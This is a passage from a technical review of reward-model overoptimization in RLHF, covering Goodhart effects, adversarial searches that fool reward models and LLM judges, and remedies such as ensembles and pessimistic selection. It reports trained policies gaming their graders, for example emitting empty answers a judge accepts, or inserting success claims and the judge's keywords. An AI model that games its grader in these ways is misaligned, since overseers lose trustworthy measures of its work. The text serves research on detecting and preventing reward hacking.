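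Crome also did better under best-of-n. GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 28% of comparisons at n = 4 and 45% at n = 32, while it preferred an ordinary reward model's choice in 14% and 22%. Srivastava and colleagues see the gains at larger n as a sign of robustness to rare spurious features. But ties fell from 58% to 33% over the same range, and Crome won about two-thirds of the untied comparisons at every n. That share should have risen if the ordinary model had increasingly picked exploits that Crome avoided. The results show that Crome is a better reward model, but they don't show that it prevents a decline in quality as n grows.

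Remedies from 2026 mostly intervene inside the reward model, with mixed results. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the internal representation into factors that should and should not affect the reward, and reports less sensitivity to length and flattery. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts individual neurons. This improved accuracy on pairs where the better answer was shorter or had fewer exclamation marks, but reduced it where the better answer had fewer paragraphs. *One Bias After Another* (2026) removes an internal direction associated with agreeing with the user. One 8-billion-parameter reward model then favored a user's wrong suggestion less often on general-knowledge questions (36.2%, down from 50.0%) but more often on arithmetic problems (88.7%, up from 75.6%).

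### Whether exploitation moves to another feature

Removing one spurious feature from the proxy can postpone a decline in gold reward without preventing it, as a small extension of the length model shows. Suppose the proxy reward is I + W + C, where I is informativeness, W is wordiness and C is unwarranted confidence, all independent and standard normal. The gold reward is quality, I − 0.2W² − 0.2C². Under exponential weighting, gold reward peaks 0.63 above its starting value at 2.3 nats. If the developer removes W from the proxy, the peak gain doubles to 1.25 and moves to 6.25 nats, but gold reward still declines beyond that point. At 6 nats, average unwarranted confidence is 2.45 instead of 2, because some of the KL divergence that came from increasing wordiness now comes from increasing confidence.

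Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, report a similar shift in real training runs. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model against an 8-billion-parameter reward model using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. Some runs subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. This penalty shortened the answers, but the trained model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both the rise in confidence and the loss of accuracy.

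The length penalty could have raised confidence and lowered accuracy directly, because shorter answers have less room for caveats and working. The shift therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the policy found a new feature to exploit. Researchers could check this by rewriting the original policy's answers to be shorter and seeing whether confidence rises as much as it did under the penalty.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that developers cannot detect such failures by testing a reward model on a fixed set of responses. A remedy that works, one that moves the bias to another feature and one that overcorrects can all produce the same scores on that set, even if the testers know the true reward of every response. Developers can tell them apart only by optimizing against the corrected reward model and measuring both the quality and the other features of the resulting responses. The researchers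 surveyed 30 published remedies and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias.

*Unlocking the Critic* (September 2026) comes closer to this standard by tracking both accuracy on competition mathematics and answer length during reinforcement learning. Four runs applied different amounts of length correction to the same learned score. Answers became 35.2% shorter with no correction, 4.2% shorter and 12.8% longer with intermediate amounts, and 33.6% longer with full correction. No run improved accuracy substantially and kept the improvement, not even the one where length changed by only 4.2%. This suggests that length was not the only problem, though the paper does not attribute the changes in accuracy to any one cause.

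### Does causal Goodhart look regressional in a curve?

Gao and colleagues expected causal Goodhart to look like regressional Goodhart but did not test this, and apparently nobody has since. Whether it is true depends on how the spurious feature affects quality and on the optimization method.

In the earlier length examples, the claim holds under best-of-n if filler is harmless or if each extra unit does the same small amount of harm, but it fails if each extra unit does more harm than the last. Some of the decline that Gao and colleagues attributed to extremal Goodhart could therefore be due to causal Goodhart.

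Reinforcement learning can make gold reward decline even when the harm from a spurious feature is constant. Suppose a policy first adds useful facts until proxy and gold reward have both risen by 1. It then runs out of facts and adds filler, which lowers gold reward by 0.1 for each further point of proxy reward. When proxy reward has risen by 6 in total, the gain in gold reward has fallen to 0.5. A plot of gold reward against proxy reward would look as if the relation between them stops holding at extreme scores, although filler did not improve answers at any length.

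Experimenters could test the effect of length directly by adding a length bonus to the gold scores before labelling comparisons, training a proxy on those labels and evaluating it with the original gold scores. They would first need to rewrite responses to check that filler does not raise the gold model's scores. If best-of-n gold reward matched that of a baseline with random noise and the same accuracy, Gao and colleagues' expectation would hold for length.

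### Telling causal from extremal

Gao and colleagues mention that optimized policies in their other experiments wrote very long answers where short ones would have been better. Such answers fit both the causal and the extremal account of length. Distinguishing the two requires testing how extra length affects quality when answers are still of ordinary length.

The earlier extremal example, with quality 0.71L − 0.1L², gives these effects of lengthening an answer by one standard deviation:

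| Length before the change | Change in proxy reward | Change in quality if extremal | Change in quality if useless filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | +1 | +0.61 | 0 |
| 3 standard deviations above average | +1 | +0.01 | 0 |
| 5 standard deviations above average | +1 | −0.39 | 0 |

The top row separates the accounts. Long answers alone might not, because filler can also be harmful, and then quality falls in both cases.

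A rewriter told to "make this answer longer" may add facts, which would improve quality even under the causal account. The test therefore needs some rewrites that say the same thing in more words and others that add facts without changing the length. Under causal Goodhart, only the added facts should improve judged quality, but extra words alone should still raise the proxy reward.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' results correspond to the top row. Jargon and vagueness look like causal Goodhart, because adding more of them to an ordinary answer raised the reward models' scores without making people like it more. Lists are a better candidate for extremal Goodhart, since people liked them in ordinary answers and any harm would have to come from overuse.

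A feature can also change category during training. Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious relative to a particular distribution of responses. Length could therefore be useful among answers of 100 tokens and spurious among answers of 230. Testing this would require repeating the rewrites on responses from several stages of the same training run, with people or a gold model judging each pair.

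## Whether trained policies find adversarial examples

Researchers can find nonsense that leading reward models score above good answers if they search for it. Ordinary training against a learned reward model rarely seems to produce such text, although it can produce other kinds of bad writing. Results have been worse when general-purpose language models act as judges, with several ordinary training runs ending in policies that give empty or nearly empty answers.

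### Four tests for an adversarial example

The weak sense of "adversarial example" is too broad to separate such inputs from padding or random error. Four tests narrow it down:

1. The reward model scores the response far above the starting policy's usual responses.
2. Any reader would call the response poor.
3. The starting policy would almost never write it.
4. A reward model trained independently does not score it highly.

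Random error almost never gives a high score to a response bad enough to pass the test of poor quality. In the usual example, gold reward and error are independent and standard normal. The winner of best-of-100 then scores 3.55 on average, and a response with that score has less than a one in ten million chance of a gold reward below −1.96. The test of implausibility excludes failures that best-of-n could also find, and the comparison with another reward model excludes tendencies that reward models share, such as scoring longer responses higher.

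| | Very high score | Plainly poor | Implausible | Other model not fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Yes | Almost never | No | Usually |
| Padding | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely | No |
| Failure on unfamiliar text | Yes | Often | Often | Varies |
| Adversarial example | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Comparison with another model is the least reliable test, because some inputs cause errors in several models. Such an input may still be an adversarial example, but we can't tell it from a shared bias by scores alone. Many extreme preferences do seem to be specific to one reward model. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) ranked single-token answers to a question by the scores of ten reward models. The rankings differed starkly, even between models from the same developer.

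None of the tests concerns the policy's intentions. A policy might deliberately manipulate its grader with fluent prose that fails most of them.

### What dedicated search finds

Reward models have weak points close to ordinary text. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) took 100 prompts on which their reward models correctly ranked one good answer above three rejected ones. They edited the rejected answers step by step, trying 256 variants at each step, until the reward model preferred the edited answer to the good one. Swapping in words that fit the context succeeded 99.3% of the time against an ordinary 3-billion-parameter reward model, after 49 steps on average. Crude edits, such as swapping letters and duplicating words, succeeded 93.3% of the time. A 49-step search scores about 12,500 variants of one answer,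 far more than the handful of samples per prompt that a policy training step usually scores.

Text that is further from ordinary writing can score much higher. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model by reinforcement learning but scrambled its output before the reward model scored it. The reward model therefore scored gibberish from the start, and training adjusted the gibberish to raise the score. They tried two kinds of scrambling on a reward model that had ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

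| Text | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Optimized gibberish, first scrambling | 33.6 | 97.6% |
| Optimized gibberish, second scrambling | 43.8 | 100% |

This reward model gives random tokens low scores, so it doesn't simply overrate anything unfamiliar. The optimized text scores high despite its poor quality, and no ordinary policy would write it. Zhang, Huo and colleagues also found such text for a second reward model, but they ran a new search to find it and did not test whether the same text scored high on both.

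Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, built disagreement between reward models into the search itself. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to find responses that one reward model likes and another dislikes. Let U₁ be the score from the target model and U₂ the score from the other, both standardized, and let T be the target model's average score for the starting policy's responses to the prompt. The policy then receives

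U₁ − λU₂ if U₁ > T, and U₁ − C otherwise.

The constant C makes any response that misses the threshold worth less than any that passes it. The weight λ was between 8 and 12, so for responses that pass, lowering U₂ by one point counts as much as raising U₁ by about ten.

Adv-RM was tested with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 8-billion-parameter proxies. Under the strict criterion, an attack succeeds if the proxy reward is above its average for the starting policy and the gold reward is more than 1.96 standard deviations below its own average. Adv-RM met this criterion on 93% of training prompts and all test prompts. If gold reward and error were independent standard normals, only about one ordinary response in 3,200 would meet it.

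Adv-RM also worked against three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. In 79% to 100% of cases, human raters judged the response that the reward model scored higher to be the worse one. One model gave too much credit to answers that repeated the prompt, another failed to penalise nonsense in the middle of a long text, and the third gave higher scores to answers without punctuation. Attacks on the 27-billion-parameter model transferred weakly to other models, and attacks on the other two did not transfer to each other. The limited transfer is partly by design, since the search looks for responses that a second model scores low.

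Adv-RM's responses are less clearly adversarial if an adversarial example must have a very high score. Adv-RM only requires them to score above the starting policy's average, and in the synthetic experiment their proxy rewards were about the same as those of ordinary responses. Maximizing proxy reward does not favor them over good answers with the same score.

### What ordinary training produces

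Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce text as bad as some of these examples. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers at OpenAI deliberately overoptimized a policy against a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model. Given a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics, the policy wrote that he "stubbornly postponees" it, added a string of question marks, and ended with a plea to change an unnamed policy. It used nearly the same phrases for posts about a colleague who watched films at work and a girlfriend who read private messages.

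These summaries are poor, and the starting policy would almost never have written them. But they mention the subject of each post, whereas the gibberish that dedicated search finds is meaningless. The stock phrases seem to have raised the score a little each time the policy used them. Without scores from a second reward model, we can't tell whether the phrases exploited a weakness of one model or a preference that several shared.

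Trained policies more often produce overly long or heavily formatted answers, which fail most of the tests for adversarial examples. Long answers and lists are plausible text, people often like them in moderation, and reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to agree in scoring them higher.

Bukharin and colleagues made the most direct comparison between ordinary training and dedicated search. They trained an ordinary policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best result, then counted its outputs as attacks. This comparison uses a looser criterion, which counts any pair in which the proxy prefers the response with the lower gold reward.

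| Share of prompts with a successful attack | Looser criterion | Strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Overoptimized policy, training prompts | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Overoptimized policy, test prompts | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Adv-RM, training prompts | 99.3% | 92.9% |
| Adv-RM, test prompts | 100% | 100% |

The comparison favours Adv-RM somewhat, because it could choose the best of four attempts per prompt. Even so, the overoptimized policy mostly wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. For the three leading reward models, human raters disagreed with the model's preference for an overoptimized answer in 18% to 24% of cases. A reward model with 75% accuracy would misrank 25% of random pairs, so these figures don't suggest the policies had found special weak points. But the runs lasted only 150 steps in the synthetic setting and 240 with real reward models, and longer training might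 have led to further overoptimization.

### Collapse against language-model judges

Training has gone wrong more dramatically when the grader is a judge, a general-purpose or specialized language model that reads the policy's answer and decides whether it is correct. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) examined 20 ordinary training runs on mathematics problems and collected 160,000 outputs. The judge wrongly accepted 13,190 of them, of which 11,594 were empty. In one run, the policy wrote coherent solutions until step 149 and nothing but empty strings by step 170. Adversarial Goodhart predicts this sudden drop, which happened here without a dedicated search for adversarial examples.

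A similar collapse prompted the research in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), although the judge in that run had 72 billion parameters and the policy only 7 billion. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a subtler failure. A model trained to predict how software environments respond to an agent's actions learned to insert remarks that the operation had succeeded and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Such text is fluent and would probably influence other judges too, so it resembles padding more than gibberish.

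A policy can easily produce an empty answer because it only has to stop early. A judge that accepts or rejects answers can also give an empty one the maximum score, while a preference reward model has usually been trained on comparisons in which a real answer beats a useless one. These runs therefore show that a policy can find a grader's weak points through ordinary training, but they are limited evidence about reward models.

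### Why training usually stays near plausible text

Whether a policy finds a weak point depends on how often it samples the right kind of response as well as on how the grader treats it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured both for 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a lone symbol or an unsupported claim to be correct. They define a pattern's exposure as

exposure = responses per training step × share with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts.

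A 1.5-billion-parameter policy was trained with GRPO against seven judges. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

Exploitation happened only because the experimenters had added the patterns to the policy's earlier training data. The original policy produced them in 19 of 174,760 responses. At 256 responses per step, even a judge that accepted every response containing them would have rewarded only about 0.028 such responses per step. In the runs with exploitation, the winning pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before its use rose sharply. At that rate, reaching 234 rewards would take more than 8,000 steps unless the pattern became more common. Control runs without the added patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

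Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems, where an accepted exploit may be the only success among the responses that GRPO compares. An exploit therefore changed the policy about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones.

These results don't transfer directly to reward models, because a reward model gives partial credit. A policy can follow small improvements in score towards text it never wrote at the start of training, whereas a judge that only accepts or rejects gives no such guidance. The 2020 summaries may have developed this way.

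An ordinary policy that happened to write some gibberish, however, would usually lose reward and learn to avoid it. The reward model in the gibberish experiments gave random tokens an average of −3.4, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers. Zhang, Huo and colleagues avoided this problem by starting among scrambled text, which averaged −18.2 before training and 43.8 afterwards. Standard reinforcement learning could therefore find the reward model's weak points once good answers were no longer available as an alternative.

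A KL penalty also makes it harder for a trained policy to exploit adversarial examples. If the starting policy gives each token of some gibberish a log-probability of about −10, a policy that always writes the same 2,048 tokens of it has a KL divergence of about 20,000 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 2,000 points, but the best gibberish scored only 26 points more than GPT-5's answers. The gain would exceed the penalty only if β were below about 0.001. This agrees with the token search in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, which found no extreme scores at low KL divergence. The newer search found much higher scores on a different reward model, but they also require a large KL divergence.

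Repetition adds less divergence, because language models assign high probability to continuing a repeated phrase. Suppose the policy writes an improbable 20-token phrase at 10 nats per token, then repeats it for about 2,000 tokens at 0.1 nats each, for a total of about 400 nats. A reward gain of 26 points would exceed the penalty at β = 0.05 (about 20 points) but not at β = 0.1 (about 40 points). The smaller penalty may be one reason why repetition is a common form of degenerate output.

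Gao and colleagues note that even without an explicit KL penalty, PPO discourages large changes from one update to the next, which slows the policy's movement away from its starting point. In their experiments, this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did, and they did not know why.

The Adv-RM results complicate the argument from limited exploration. The Adv-RM search started from an ordinary chat model and used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, yet it found strange and poor responses. The main difference from ordinary training was the objective, which rewarded the policy for getting low scores from a second reward model. When Bukharin and colleagues gave the two models equal weight, the strict success rate fell from 93% to 16%. Ordinary policies may therefore miss many weak points because exploiting them earns no more reward than writing a good answer.

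### Feeding adversarial examples back into training

If ordinary training exploits such weak points, removing them from the reward model should delay overoptimization. Bukharin and colleagues kept the responses that the target model scored above the threshold and on which the two reward models disagreed unusually strongly. They paired each with an above-average response from the starting policy and labelled the adversarial response as worse, without asking people to check. They then added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

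With real preference data, policies trained against the new reward models kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary reward model. In the synthetic setting, their gold reward declined very little, and their answers did not grow much longer. Their peak gold reward was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was avoiding the later decline. The procedure took three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF.

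At least three explanations predict such a delay:

- The ordinary policy would have reached these weak points, and the new pairs removed them.
- The new pairs taught the reward model to give low scores to unusual text in general, which would also help with extremal Goodhart.
- The new pairs weakened a spurious preference, such as one for length, which would help with causal Goodhart.

The first explanation fits poorly with the ordinary policy's outputs. After three times the best number of training steps, at most 2.9% of the policy's outputs met the strict criterion. Even if each of those had a gold reward five standard deviations below average, they would lower the average by only about 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the benefit probably came from changes in how the reward model scored other responses.

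One comparison method, RRM, is a partial control because it also exposes the reward model to unsuitable text, but without searching for overrated examples. It adds pairs in which the rejected response answers a different prompt. RRM made training more stable than usual, though less stable than Adv-RM did. Training on overrated examples therefore seems to improve the reward model in a way that training on randomly chosen ones does not. It's still unclear whether the improvement comes from correcting errors that a policy would have exploited or from exposure to unusual responses more broadly. Rescoring the late outputs of an ordinary run with the Adv-RM-trained reward model would help by showing which of them lose their high scores.

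Tamber and colleagues also trained policies against hardened reward models. A judge preferred these policies' answers to those of policies trained against an ordinary reward model in about 46% of comparisons, and preferred the ordinary policies' answers in 39% to 43%. The policies trained against hardened models also stayed closer to the starting policy. But the ordinary policies still beat the untrained model, so they had not visibly collapsed. The advantage of hardening was also slightly larger under the stronger KL penalty, at about 6 to 7 percentage points, than under the weaker one, at 4. If the ordinary policies had been finding more weak points as they moved away from plausible text, the gap should have been larger under the weaker penalty.

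### How far the correction spreads

If a reward model's flaws are systematic, correcting some exploits should also protect it against others. The results are mixed. Tamber and colleagues combined several kinds of adversarial training and repeated their attacks on the 3-billion-parameter reward model:

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Crude edits to letters and words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
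| Token swaps that use the model's gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Word swaps that fit the context | 99.3% | 97.0% |

The combined training did not include word swaps that fit the context, but it raised the average number of steps they needed from 49 to 83. The swaps still nearly always worked. This slowdown may be enough protection, because a policy in ordinary training tries far fewer variants of each answer than these searches do.

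Adv-RM's own attack fails after two rounds, but this is limited evidence of safety because the attack can't find responses that both of its reward models overrate. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the trained policies worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the examples. Some automatic labels may also be wrong. For two of the three leading reward models, human raters judged the adversarial response no worse in about a fifth of cases.

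Continual retraining carries a related risk. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes methods in which the reward model and the policy adapt to each other in alternating steps, sometimes without new human labels. The survey warns that the two can converge on shared shortcuts instead of the intended goal. The proxy reward would then look stable, and only an outside measure of quality would reveal the problem.

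### Deliberate manipulation

None of these experiments shows a policy deliberately manipulating a reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, but that judgment may not hold for today's far more capable models.

A policy's outputs alone are poor evidence that it intends to exploit its grader. The policy in *Qwen-AgentWorld* repeated the judge's key terms, which looks deliberate, but training would reinforce those words even if the policy had no representation of a judge. To test for intent, experimenters could tell the policy that a different grader with different preferences will score its answers, and observe what it writes before any further training. The repetition should persist if it is a learned habit, but the answers should shift toward the new grader's preferences if the policy is deliberately catering to its grader.

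## What ensembles and other uncertainty-based remedies show

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models for the same task into a single proxy reward. In experiments, ensembles raised gold reward and often delayed or prevented its decline, but policies still exploited preferences that most of the models shared.

### Three ways to combine reward models

Suppose k reward models give a response the scores U₁, …, U_k, with average Ū. Developers can use:

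- the mean, Ū;
- the worst case, which is the lowest of the k scores;
- the mean minus a variance penalty, Ū − λ · (1/k) Σ(Uᵢ − Ū)², where λ sets the size of the penalty.

For example, suppose five models give a disputed response the scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3, and all give a safe response 0.8. The disputed response has the higher mean, 1 to 0.8. But it scores −3 under the worst-case rule and −1 under a variance penalty with λ = 0.5, so the safe response ranks higher under both.

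As explained earlier, averaging reduces only the error that the models don't share. If each model's error has variance s² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average error has variance

[k · s² + k(k − 1) · ρs²]/k² = s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

If the reward models' errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance to 60% of a single model's, and averaging 20 reduces it to 52.5%. Adding more models can't reduce it below 50%.

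If random error is the only problem, the mean is the best of the three rules. Suppose gold reward and each model's error are normal with variance 1, and ρ = 0.5. Best-of-100 then gives a gold reward of 1.77 with a single model and 1.98 with the mean of five. The worst-case rule gives about 1.9, because the lowest of five scores varies more than their average. The variance penalty with λ = 0.5 gives about 1.97, because the disagreement it penalizes is due to chance. These conservative rules can beat the mean only if the models disagree more about overrated responses than about others.

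Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula,

combined reward = −β log[(1/k) Σ e^(−Uᵢ/β)].

The formula approaches the mean score when β is large and the lowest score when β is near zero. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus a variance penalty, which is the variance divided by 2β. For other distributions, that penalty can be too large. For example, if eight models score a response 2 and two score it −1, the formula gives −0.68 at β = 0.2, but subtracting the variance penalty from the mean gives −2.2, which is lower than any model's score.

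Setting β to the KL penalty coefficient would remove the need to tune λ, but the resulting λ is far from what has worked in practice. A KL coefficient of 0.01 gives λ = 50, about 100 times the value in the main experiment on variance penalties. Hahami and colleagues suggest that tuned values of λ may compensate for poorly calibrated models. They also note that a variance estimated from five models has a relative error of about 71%.

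### Ensembles tested against a gold model

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested the three rules in 2023 with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. The five reward models in each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same 46,000 comparisons. They differed only in a random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. Some runs used the 25% label noise mentioned earlier, which imitates disagreement among human annotators.

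In best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles reached a final gold reward about 30% higher than the average single model's, and about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores eventually led to a decline in gold reward, but the two conservative rules showed no decline up to n = 12,500 (8.4 nats).

In reinforcement learning with PPO, the conservative rules reduced the decline but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered gold reward considerably.

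The experiment also compared responses directly. These are the shares of comparisons in which the ensemble's response had a higher gold reward than a single model's, with noisy labels:

| Reward model size | Optimization | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

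Most of the benefit came from averaging under best-of-n, but the variance penalty made more difference under PPO. This pattern fits extremal Goodhart, since PPO can reach text less like the reward models' training data, but it also fits PPO exploiting a weakness in just one of the five models.

The growth in disagreement during training is better evidence that random error is not the whole explanation. When PPO optimized the models' mean score, the variance among their scores rose from the starting policy's text to the trained policy's, about 2.5-fold with noisy labels and almost threefold without them. Normally distributed random error of constant size would not cause this, because reweighting responses by their mean score would then leave the average disagreement unchanged. With a variance penalty, disagreement rose by only about 20% in the noisy-label runs.

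Some of the decline under best-of-n also depended on the seed. Of the five 44-million-parameter models, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. Since independent normal error cannot make gold reward fall, some seeds must have produced a more harmful kind of error that did not show up in average accuracy.

An ensemble may delay a decline without removing its cause. In the earlier example, right answers led by 1 point, the standard deviations were 1 for right answers and 1.25 for wrong ones, and the decline began around n = 3,000. Halving both standard deviations delays the decline until about n = 8 × 10¹³, although wrong answers still have the longer upper tail.

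### Ensembles trained on human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five T5 reward models on human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. The models in some ensembles differed only in fine-tuning seed, while those in others also differed in pretraining seed. For summaries scored with the largest reward models, best-of-64 beat the starting policy in 85.3% of comparisons when using a single reward model, 87.3% when using the mean score of a fine-tuning ensemble, and 90.0% when using the mean score of a pretraining ensemble.

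A simple calculation shows that these best-of-n gains are about what random error predicts. The seed comparison described earlier gives the share of score variance peculiar to each kind of seed, and averaging five models removes four-fifths of it. If scores are jointly normal, the evaluator's score should rise in proportion to one over the standard deviation of the combined score. This predicts how many times larger the gain from a pretraining ensemble should be than the gain from a fine-tuning ensemble:

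| Task | Reward model size | Predicted ratio of gains | Measured ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Summaries | 770 million | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Dialogue | 220 million | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Dialogue | 770 million | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Dialogue | 3 billion | 1.8 | 1.7 |

Some of the gains are small, so the close agreement is partly luck. A systematic quirk of one seed would also fit these figures if its effects on the scores were roughly normally distributed. The figures can be explained without a failure at extreme scores.

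The results for the other rules are broadly similar. With the largest reward models, the mean did best on both tasks, while the worst-case rule achieved 61% of the mean's gain for summaries and 39% for dialogue. If the errors were random, that share would be about 65%. The conservative rules did slightly better than the mean only for summaries with the smaller reward models, and not in every case.

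Reinforcement learning produced clear declines. These are the evaluator's average scores for dialogue policies trained against the smallest reward models:

| KL coefficient | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | Pretraining ensemble, mean | Pretraining ensemble, mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

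Varying the pretraining seed removed much of the decline, which means that part came from errors that depend on how the base model represents text. Penalizing disagreement did worse than plain averaging here. With 770-million-parameter models, the score for a single model fell from 1.83 to 1.51 between the two weakest penalties, but the score for the mean of either kind of ensemble rose.

### Errors that survive an ensemble

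Eisenstein and colleagues looked for changes in the policies' writing that ensembles did not prevent. Besides the lists and longer summaries described earlier, they found that summarization policies copied more from the source. The longest passage shared by a summary and its source doubled in length, although the labellers had only slightly favoured copying.

On a third task, the reward model scored summaries for factual consistency with their source. All five reward models led policies to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, probably because a summary with less information is less likely to contain an error. Ensembles helped only slightly on this task, and varying the pretraining seed made little difference.

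An error can survive averaging even when not every model shares it, as the preference for lists did. Suppose three of five models add a point for a list and two add nothing. The mean then adds 0.6, and a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 reduces that to 0.48. Only the worst-case rule removes the bonus entirely.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles underestimate uncertainty far from the training data because the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. This would be a case of extremal Goodhart that an ensemble can't detect. But models can also share spurious preferences and errors caused by wrong labels. So if an error survives ensembling, we can infer that the models share it, but not which mechanism produced it.

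The two experiments differ in several ways that help explain their conclusions:

| | *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | From a gold model, some flipped at random | From people on the preference tasks |
| Responses in the comparisons | Written by the starting policy | For dialogue, written by a 52-billion-parameter model |
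| Differences between reward models | Fine-tuning seed | Fine-tuning seed, or pretraining seed as well |
| Length of PPO training | Usually 3,000 steps | 20,000 steps at each KL coefficient |
| Evaluation | The gold model that supplied the labels | A larger reward model, PaLM 2 and inspection of outputs |

Random label flips don't reproduce the consistent preference for certain features that human choices may show. A gold model's scores also can't be used to detect its own biases. If it gives long answers higher scores, a policy that learns to write them appears to have improved. Ensembles can therefore prevent the decline in gold score without eliminating reward hacking.

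Some errors seem to survive even in the gold-model experiment. In a sample answer to a request for an analogy explaining cloud computing, a policy trained with the variance penalty compares the cloud to a library, then writes five times that users can access data quickly.

### Weight averaging and newer penalties

Running five reward models takes a lot of compute. Weight averaging, which Ramé and co-workers proposed for reward models in 2024, averages the parameters of several models into one that needs no more compute to run than any of them. If the models differ only in a final linear layer, the averaged model's score is exactly the mean of their scores, but otherwise it can differ from the mean. Hahami and colleagues note that weight averaging loses the information in the models' disagreement.

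The weight-averaging work that Eisenstein and colleagues cite uses only models that share a pretraining run, so it can't be expected to remove errors that come from pretraining. In Eisenstein and colleagues' own largest summarization models, about 24% of score variance was specific to the individual model when both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds varied, but only 11% when just the fine-tuning seed varied.

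*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward when either the models or the human annotators disagree. Annotator disagreement could reveal doubtful preferences that model disagreement would miss, because reward models trained on the same labels would all learn those preferences with confidence.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a policy closer to its starting point while it learns from fixed data can worsen reward hacking when it later learns online. This doesn't contradict the ensemble results, because it concerns a constraint on the policy rather than a penalty on reward model disagreement.

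### Pessimistic selection and coverage

Pessimism doesn't require an ensemble. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how to choose among sampled responses with a single imperfect reward model. They measure its error by ε² = E_π₀[Z²], the mean squared error on the starting policy's responses. They also use a coverage coefficient, which measures how far a policy π departs from what the starting policy already writes:

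C = E_π[π(y)/π₀(y)].

A low C means good coverage. If π samples only from the best 1% of the starting policy's responses, keeping their relative probabilities, then C = 100.

Coverage limits how much a policy can exploit errors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average absolute error under π is at most √(C · ε²). For best-of-n, C is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2, so this limit grows roughly as √n.

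The average error comes close to the limit when errors are rare and large. In the earlier example, one response in 1,000 was an exploit that the reward model overrated by 8 points, so ε² = 0.064. At n = 1,000, the limit is 5.7 and the average error is 5.1. With independent standard normal V and Z, the limit at the same n is 22, but the average error is 2.3.

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can lose gold reward at roughly this √n rate, even when the starting policy covers good responses well. Increasing n makes a good response more likely to appear in the batch, but it also makes best-of-n more likely to select an overrated one.

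Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. It gives each response the weight

w = max{(U − t)/b, 0},

where b sets the degree of caution and t makes the weights average 1. It accepts sampled responses with probability proportional to w and returns the first one it accepts. These weights maximize E[U] − b(C − 1)/2, so the method directly penalizes poor coverage.

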